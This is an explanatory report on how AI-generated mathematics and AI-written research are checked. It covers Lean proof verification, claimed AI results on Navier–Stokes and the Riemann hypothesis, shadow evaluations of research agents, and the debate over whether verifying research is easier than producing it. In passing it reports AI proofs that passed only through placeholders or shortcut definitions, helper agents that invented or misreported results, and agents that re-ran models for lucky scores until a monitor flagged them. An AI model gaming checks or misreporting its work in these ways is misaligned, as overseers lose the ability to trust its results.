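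A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that if a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written other versions of the kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, according to "Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results" in the *Hindustan Times*.

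In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat that part as proved. This is useful for unfinished work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs because they relied on this placeholder, although Lean had compiled them all. Checkers can catch it by asking Lean to list every axiom, or basic assumption, that a theorem depends on. A normal proof depends on at most three standard axioms.

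The list of axioms also shows when a proof relies on compiled code. To save time, an author can have Lean run a long calculation this way and accept the answer, so the kernel never checks the steps. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used a bug in Lean to write a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the main fault about three hours after the bug report. Anyone who had printed the bogus proof's axioms would have seen a fourth entry for its use of compiled code.

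### The falling cost of translation

Translating a proof into a form that a computer can check used to take years. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Mathematicians finished a formal proof of it in 2014, after more than a decade of work. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 17 hours that OpenAI reported for formalizing a research result with an old estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. At 40 hours a page, the result's 166-page manuscript would have taken one person 6,640 hours, or nearly four years, and cost $664,000 at $100 an hour. These figures are probably low, because a research manuscript is denser than a textbook.

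The drop from 6,640 hours to 17 is a factor of only about 390, not the roughly four orders of magnitude in the cost collapse Thakker describes. The two figures also measure different things, since one counts a person's labor and the other counts elapsed time for an AI system whose computing cost OpenAI did not give.

In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with several years of grant funding. In autumn 2026 Claude completed the project in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of Lean, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). By contrast, Alex Kontorovich's project to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, had relied on software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

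### Whether the statement is the right one

A machine check verifies only the statement written in the code. In the example above, suppose someone defines a whole number n as even if n = 2k for some number k, and forgets to require that k be whole. Then 7 is even, because 7 = 2 × 3.5, and so is every other whole number. Lean would accept the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be trivial. The list of axioms would look normal because the mistake is in the definition, not the proof.

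Mistakes in formal statements and definitions occur in research too. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a formalization in the theory of gases where a class of functions in the statement turned out to contain only the zero function, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted the formalization, and a human reviewer caught the error. In another project, 34 of 71 tasks that AI agents had completed in Lean passed because of a shortcut in a definition and had no real proof.

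Comparing a formal statement with a claim usually takes far less reading than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter. However, the statement and definitions can be the hard part to write. On a Lean community forum in 2025, Buzzard recalled a challenge from the mathematician Peter Scholze. Volunteers took six months to formalize one part of the argument, a proof of about eight pages that used only undergraduate-level objects. The remaining ten lines involved more advanced concepts that Lean did not yet have, and took over a year. Buzzard has long opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

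One safeguard is to settle the theorem statements before the agents start on the proofs. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents received two AI-assisted papers and a separate file with the exact theorems to prove. They formalized all seven theorems with no placeholders. A person who trusts that file does not have to read the thousands of lines of proof.

### The Riemann zeta bound

The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but in about a day and a half it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026).

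The model wrote about 31 million tokens. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, this would cost $1,550, enough to pay for about two days of an expert's time at $100 an hour. To check the result, mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for specific gaps, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, reviewed it as well. The team also formalized the proof in Lean. It seems very likely that the people involved spent more than two days on this between them, in which case their time cost more than the model's output. An independent proof by another method later gave the same bounds.

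### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took less time to check than to generate. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth. On 8 September 2026, the company announced a proof that a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Formalizing and checking the proof with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours, or 16 percent of the total time.

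OpenAI's agents worked on several famous problems and used about 300 billion tokens in all. Counting all of those tokens toward Navier–Stokes more than doubles the generation cost, although the agents also produced a result on the related Euler equations.

The earlier estimate of the price to a customer was several million dollars or more. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports another estimate, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, of about $22 million. If a specialist paid $100 an hour needs an hour for each of the 166 pages, one full reading costs $16,600, and ten readings cost less than 1 percent of $22 million. Checking this proof would have been far cheaper than producing it, even without Lean.

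Human checking took longer. An outside rebuild of the Lean files and an audit of their axioms came nine days after the announcement, and human review of the manuscript was still unfinished in late September. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its rules for awarding the prize require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

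Within two weeks, mathematicians believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the manuscript would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

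A Lean check shows that the theorem is true, but the proof in the paper may still contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this happens. An AI system starts with a formal statement and a written proof, then writes a Lean version and revises it until Lean accepts it. The accepted proof need not follow the written one, and if the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to find a different argument to succeed.

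They show this with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of their argument, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it could wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

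Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean code and described two mismatches. The first is in an estimate of how smooth a function must be for the solution of a certain equation to be smooth as well. To control m derivatives of the solution, the manuscript requires m + 4 derivatives of the function, while the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so the Lean version is weaker. The second is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the manuscript and the code use different arguments and reach different bounds that are hard to compare.

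Neither mismatch shows that the manuscript is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the manuscript still needs ordinary review, and a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on Lean for it.

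Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity may require solving a mathematical problem that no algorithm can solve in general. People and AI systems can still compare a particular paper with its code. The comparison is slow by hand, but GPT-6 Astra explained each Navier–Stokes mismatch in about three minutes after the researchers had told it which estimate to examine.

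Authors can also report the differences themselves. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), which builds on the zeta bound, lists three points where its formal proof departs from the written one. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), an earlier paper in the same line, lists five parts of its argument that Lean did not check and that are only assumptions in its code. The code contains no placeholder and depends only on the three standard axioms. The list of axioms leaves out assumptions written into a theorem's statement, so a reader who looked only at that list would think the proof was complete.

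### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company said that the others could contain errors. If each manuscript took three working days to review, as Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for the items in their corpus, one person would need 2,166 working days, or about nine years, to review them all. The First Proof organizers used about 30 referees for 39 solutions, and at that ratio the 722 manuscripts would need more than 550 referees.

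Several groups and individuals do this work. OpenAI has set up an advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to help review and release its results. Other mathematicians choose results that interest them. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several who have worked on OpenAI's results in Lean. Manfredi formalized an estimate for a class of functions called infinity-harmonic. Navot and Zuiddam independently extended a bound on the cost of multiplying matrices to more general number systems. Because OpenAI had already formalized one theorem, Murphy could use it as a step in new proofs without checking it again.

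The same paper shows why a list of formalized results needs careful reading. The Calderón problem asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine how well each part of its interior conducts electricity. OpenAI published a Lean proof that the answer is no under certain conditions. That proof does not cover the theorem in the paper's title, which shows that the answer is yes under other conditions.

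OpenAI has continued to formalize new results quickly. In October it reported that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and it had a Lean proof one day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading the outside check, and OpenAI has promised to pay for a conference about the claim.

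### Proofs that no one has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but not the written version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 23 working years to read it.

A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Claude's proof uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in the Mathlib library, so experts could compare that definition with the classical statement by hand. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted the proof. Two of those kernels have been formally verified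 never to accept a false proof. As of 22 November, no check had rejected the proof, but some additional runs, which take many hours on a proof this long, had not finished.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, followed a similar course. In October the company announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they did not fully understand the written proof.

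| Result | Written proof | Formal proof | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann zeta bound | Condensed by mathematicians | Lean code, public | Experts inside and outside Anthropic reviewed the argument |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 166 pages, public | Lean code, public; 17 hours to write and check | Review of the manuscript unfinished in late September |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 1,147 pages, not public by mid-November | About 1 million lines | Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem |
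| Riemann hypothesis | More than 250,000 pages, not public | 17 million lines | Experts confirmed the statement within a day; nobody has read the whole proof |

### Numerical certificates

A computer can also quickly check some results outside pure mathematics. Suppose someone claims that x + y can never be less than 2.8 when x + 2y is at least 4 and 3x + y is at least 6, and supplies the numbers 0.4 and 0.2 as proof. Multiplying the first condition by 0.4 and the second by 0.2 and adding them gives x + y ≥ 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8, which proves the claim. The two numbers are called a certificate. For a problem with thousands of variables, a computer may need hours to find the certificate and less than a second to check it.

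The check is reliable only if the program that does it is correct. If the program tolerates errors of 0.02 in the sums, someone can submit the multipliers 0.41 and 0.2, which give 1.01x + 1.02y on the left and 2.84 on the right. The program would treat the left side as x + y and accept 2.84 as a lower limit on x + y, although x = 1.6 and y = 1.2 meet both conditions and add up to only 2.8.

The program that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built to certify such limits was too lenient in a similar way, although the exact cause may have been different. It had accepted 269 certificates, of which 81 (30 percent) were invalid. A single audit of the program exposed all 81, which would otherwise have looked verified.

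Proving in Lean that the checking program is correct removes most of this risk. The proof in the paper on the 83.9 percent bound required testing an inequality over a large range of values. The paper's program divides the range into small boxes and tests them one by one, visiting more than 60 million. A separate Lean theorem shows that if the program reports success on valid input, the inequality holds, so a reader doesn't need to examine the program line by line.

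A checker also needs the certificate. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. They had not yet released a data file needed for one step, so nobody else could fully check the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

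### Correct but already known

A formal proof does not show that a result is new or worth having. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a system that searched 51,000 papers for open problems and found about 6,500 candidates. Automated grading picked out 77 results, and experts reviewed 15 of them. One of the 15 later turned out to be already known.

In another project, an AI system went through 700 problems from the Erdős collection and flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that people graded, 63 were correct, but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. If Lean had checked all 200 without any extra work, it could have removed the 137 incorrect ones. Someone would still have had to read the other 63, search the literature and decide which mattered.

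## Expert judgment of open-ended research

Outside mathematics, programs can verify even less of a result than Lean can in mathematics. Experts have to judge whether the researchers asked the right question, whether the evidence bears on it, and whether the result is new and important.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on whether the answer is right. Fuzzy tasks have no such test, though some are still easy to check. For example, people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Deciding what an experiment implies is harder, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts make systematic mistakes at it.

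### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the answers as if they were reviewing for a conference. The agents could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

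They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data and become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the data they were given as a reference. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy really falls and that exploits something special about this kind of model.

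Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits and full web access. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. People stepped in three times, to work around a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and to ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. Before the runs, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

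The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the alarm paper a 1. Their reviews cover all four questions that no program can settle.

| Question | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the right question? | The agent described the traits but showed no practical use for them | Asked for an alarm, the agent argued that no alarm of the required kind would work |
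| Does the evidence bear on it? | The agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly with word lists | The agent tried a few signals and drew a conclusion about all of them |
| Is it new? | Largely (3 out of 4 for originality) | Barely (2 out of 4), because its substitute alarm closely matched earlier work |
| Does it matter? | Little, because the method did no better than an existing one (2 out of 4) | Little, because others would build on the earlier work instead (2 out of 4) |

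The word lists are an example of why this takes an expert. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted cheerful words in its output. A high count may mean only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. Re-running the code would give the same count, so a reviewer can find the flaw only by thinking about what the count measures. In the alarm paper, Nguyen recognized the agent's substitute as either a method from one earlier paper or part of the method from another. He could not tell which, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures.

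Many of the faults began with decisions in the first hours. The agent on the personality paper planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether they would work.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because grading took the experts days. If a review took two eight-hour days at $100 an hour, it cost $1,600. The agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, so each paper cost roughly $1,000 to $1,200 to generate, plus GPU costs. The two costs are similar, but the graders had already spent months on the question, and a specialist without that preparation would need longer. Grading the 166 FARS papers at two days each would take 332 working days, and for most of them there may be nobody who has already answered the same question.

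The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The verdicts were not close, though, so bias alone is unlikely to explain them. To see whether the model or the software explained the failures, they repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults. Two questions are too few to say how often agents fail, and later models may do better.

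### AI reviewers that reject everything

The agents could get AI reviews while they worked. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts raised later. It called the five personality traits "hand-picked", as Africa did, and pointed out that the failure of six signals did not show that others would fail.

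Kirgis and colleagues conclude that AI research has a generator-verifier gap, meaning that AI models seem better at judging a paper than at writing a good one. Adamczewski and Bloom used the term for problems whose answers a program can test. Here there is no such test, only another model's judgment. If that judgment were reliable, developers could use it as a training signal to improve research agents quickly, and readers could use it to screen papers cheaply.

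Kirgis and colleagues add that they cannot tell how accurate the reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected every paper would have reached the same verdicts. The two runs suggest that this reviewer seldom passes unsound papers, but they give no evidence of how often it passes sound ones. If it rejects nearly all of those too, it does not reduce the work of verification.

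Other AI reviewers have shown the same pattern. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran an AI reviewer called DeepReviewer-14B on 28 papers by five AI research systems, and it accepted none. Its average ratings for the systems ranged from 2.3 to 4.6 on a ten-point scale where 6 is acceptable, so it may still have ranked the papers sensibly. But human reviewers had accepted a paper by the highest-rated system, Zochi, at a leading computational linguistics conference. Either the AI reviewer was too strict or the human reviewers were too lenient, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Most of the models in Verma's test, by contrast, were too lenient.

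To show discernment, an AI reviewer has to accept good papers as well as reject bad ones. One test would be to mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions, hide who wrote them, and see whether the reviewer can tell the two groups apart.

The content of the reviews is better evidence of skill than the verdicts, because a program could reject every paper without identifying the right faults. But the AI reviewer listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, so someone still had to decide which were fatal. It also mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

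### Leike's case for delegating research

This matters in practice to AI alignment researchers because some of them plan to hand much of their own work to AI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when OpenAI was pursuing such a plan, Jan Leike argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so AI can do most of the producing while people concentrate on checking.

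His main evidence from research comes from conference papers. Writing one for NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours, by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Two committees reviewing the same papers still agree on 77 percent of decisions. If those figures carried over to alignment, a team with 100,000 hours available could write 100 papers or check more than 8,000.

The 77 percent figure is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement at the 2014 acceptance rate. Still, as Leike points out, 12 hours of reading produced a real signal about 1,000 hours of work.

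He also makes an argument that does not depend on conferences. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would face the same difficulty too. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. People do accept each other's results, so some checking must take less work than repeating the research.

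AI can also help with checking. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50 percent more flaws in text when a model suggested criticisms. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he again applied the principle to academic research, including alignment research.

Leike himself names exceptions. An author trying to deceive the reviewer can make a flaw very hard to find. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. A reviewer who suspects that a program is dangerous cannot run it to see what happens, and writing a new program may be easier than proving the old one safe.

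### Wentworth's objection

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, disputes the principle that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. He argues that people think checking is easy because the familiar examples, such as solving equations or guessing passwords, all come from a class of problems defined by having answers that are easy to check.

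One commenter on the post replied that if a program doesn't obviously halt, the customer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This works well for buying programs, but it works for research only when some version of the result is easy to check. Under this policy, research that can't be made easy to check goes undone.

The objection to Leike is that reviewing seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Hardly anyone would feel able to review a paper if a single missed error had terrible consequences. The commenter answered that hardly anyone would feel able to write one either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a bad result is enough to make delegation useful.

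Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to confirm a flaw once someone has identified it but much harder to confirm that there are none, which fits Nie and colleagues' results. An AI that finds real errors helps researchers improve their work, but once it stops finding them, nobody knows whether the work is sound or still has errors the AI cannot detect.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, comes from Christiano's view that solutions are generally easy to verify. If that were true, Wentworth writes, delegation would be workable in a deep and general sense.

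Markets provide some evidence both for and against the view that verifying is easier than generating. Leike notes that people can compare smartphones far more easily than they can build one, and that good phones are widely available. But he also notes that buyers cannot test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and that many do not contain what the label claims. Cheap production makes markets like the one for supplements worse, because sellers can add products faster than anyone can test them.

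### Research that can be scored

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about automating work that people can check through experiments or formal proofs than about automating conceptual work. Experiments can check, for example, whether a training method makes a model lie less often on a set of test questions. Conceptual work includes arguments about why a much more capable model would or would not try to deceive its developers.

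Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the first kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, work done for an Anthropic fellowship program. They chose ten failures of AI models, such as deception, inventing facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes, and scored each with three to five existing benchmarks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received the score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but never saw the test questions.

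The best methods were effective on all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark unknown to the agents, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

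An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The bigger saving is in verification, because a program scored every method. If an expert had spent three hours judging each of 150 attempts at $150 an hour, the judging would have cost $67,500.

People had already done part of the verification work by building the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before admitting each benchmark. Even so, a good score didn't rule out harm to the model's general abilities. A program rejected any method that clearly lowered them, but the tests were so small that drops of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. On the test of following instructions, the winning methods scored lower than the original model for all ten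 failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent had re-run the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have done better.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Another AI model ran and graded the conversations, so the result also depends on how well that model grades.

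This is strong evidence for Leike's position where a score exists. Chen and colleagues limit their claim in the same way. They chose these failures partly because a benchmark, instead of a fallible person, would decide whether a fix worked. They write that the agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Claims about untested conditions

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer wants to know that it will behave well in situations nobody has tried. No benchmark can test this directly, because any situation in the benchmark has been tried. The developer has to test substitutes, such as honesty in invented scenarios or the behavior of weaker models, and then judge how well the results predict the powerful model's behavior in untried situations.

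An overall judgment that a model is safe is harder to check than any one of the experiments behind it. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10 percent. A reviewer could approve every study and still misjudge the overall risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share the same training and may share the same blind spots.

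They give several other reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. The mistakes can also be unlike human ones. An agent testing whether a model behaves deceptively might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

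In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. A wrong safety claim, however, may come to light only after the model is in use, when the harm could be severe. A checker who catches most bad results is good enough for ordinary research but may not be for safety claims, where Wentworth's objection is strongest.

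The two kinds of research overlap, however. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. They had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals and found very different numbers, which aren't useful until someone works out what each one measures. The agents in the shadow evaluations also ran real experiments, and their papers failed because of what they chose to measure and what they concluded from it.

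Carlsmith proposes using the easier kind of research to help with the harder kind. AI agents could run many experiments on supervising AI, predicting how training carries over to new situations, and detecting deception. Better tools for these tasks would make conceptual work easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such work is worth doing but doubt that existing methods are enough. Splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones still leaves some that experts dispute, and nobody has a good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

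One proposal is to measure how well people and AI agents judge open-ended research by testing them on questions with known answers. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a project finished too recently to be in its training data, then compare its conclusions with the project's findings. They could also give non-experts a task that specialists find easy, and see which kinds of AI assistance bring the non-experts' answers closer to the specialists'. If non-experts with AI help still accept many results that specialists reject, that would be a reason for caution about relying on the same help when no specialist knows the answer.

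## Collecting new data and repeating laboratory experiments

Reading a paper, re-running its code and trying other analyses cannot show whether its data came from an unlucky sample or a contaminated cell line. To find out, someone has to collect new data and see whether the effect appears again.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 of the true ones, and 45 of the 900 false ones look significant by chance, so 64 percent of the 125 positive results are right. If other teams repeat those 125 experiments with equally good designs, about 64 true effects and one false one appear again. About 98 percent of the results that pass twice are right, but the second round takes 125 more experiments, and about 16 true effects fail it by chance.

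A new experiment needs materials, instruments, skilled people and often an ethics committee's approval. The subject being studied also limits how quickly the experiment can be done. Cells need days or weeks to grow, and an ecologist who misses a field season may wait a year for the next. As Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, some mouse models of disease give no useful reading until the animals have aged, and recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

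### The cancer biology project

The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, and Science Exchange, a marketplace for laboratory services, ran the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology from 2013 to 2020. The project tried to repeat key experiments from influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project shrank.

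| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Chosen, from 53 papers | 193 |
| Still in the project after exchanges with the original authors | 110 |
| Included in a detailed plan sent to a journal | 97 |
| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Started in a laboratory | 76 |
| Completed, from 23 papers | 50 |

None of the 193 experiments had enough published detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the authors. One paper left out how many cells the researchers had injected into the mice and on which days they had taken measurements. The team could get no data from the authors for 68 percent of the experiments, so it often had to estimate the original effect from bar heights in published graphs. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32 percent.

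For 136 experiments, the team needed a material that no company or repository supplied, such as a particular cell line. The original authors were willing to share materials for 94 of these, but the materials did not always arrive. One group agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. More than a year later, the legal agreement for the transfer was still unfinished, so the team made the plasmid itself and put it in a public repository, where other laboratories can order it.

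Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to their plans, and the laboratories could make those changes in full for only 21. In one experiment, the researchers had to wait for tumor cells to glow inside mice before giving a drug. The mice became ill but the cells never glowed, so the researchers selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study and started again. In another, at least 80 percent of the cells had to carry an added gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, then gave up as costs rose, leaving the original claim untested. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* lists four papers on which laboratories began work but stopped without any results.

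*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on 50 completed experiments that tested 158 effects. Fewer than half of the results held up, according to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*.

The cancer project took an average of 197 weeks per paper, nearly four years, and each experiment cost about $53,000. That is about 47 times the $1,120 that FARS spent on a whole AI-written paper. Nobody has yet run the eight programs of catalyst experiments that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents proposed. At $53,000 per experiment, running one from each program would cost $424,000.

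IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), an analysis by a US think tank, uses nearly the same figure, $52,574, but as the cost per paper. After allowing for administration and donated supplies, it arrives at $75,000, a quarter of the $300,000 it estimates for an original paper funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). But the cancer project's figure is per experiment, and the project completed about two experiments for each paper it got through. At $75,000 per experiment, replication would cost about $163,000 per paper, more than half the cost of the original. The NIH caps its own replication funding at $50,000, slightly less than the average cost of one of the cancer experiments.

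### Social science in the SCORE program

The largest recent replication effort in the social sciences was part of SCORE, a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, using data that the original studies had not used. For 49 percent of the claims, weighted by paper, the new test found a significant result in the same direction as the original.

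The effects were also much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, a simple study needs about 120 participants, but for 0.10 it needs about 780. The median SCORE replication had 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original studies, which gives it about a 65 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed effects that are real but much weaker than the original papers reported.

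The closest figure to a cost per replication comes from the Center for Open Science's *Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019), which announces a three-year agreement with DARPA potentially worth more than $7.6 million. Divided among the program's 296 replication attempts, that would be about $26,000 each. This is a very rough estimate, because the center's part of the program also included selecting claims and re-running analyses, and the work continued long after the three years.

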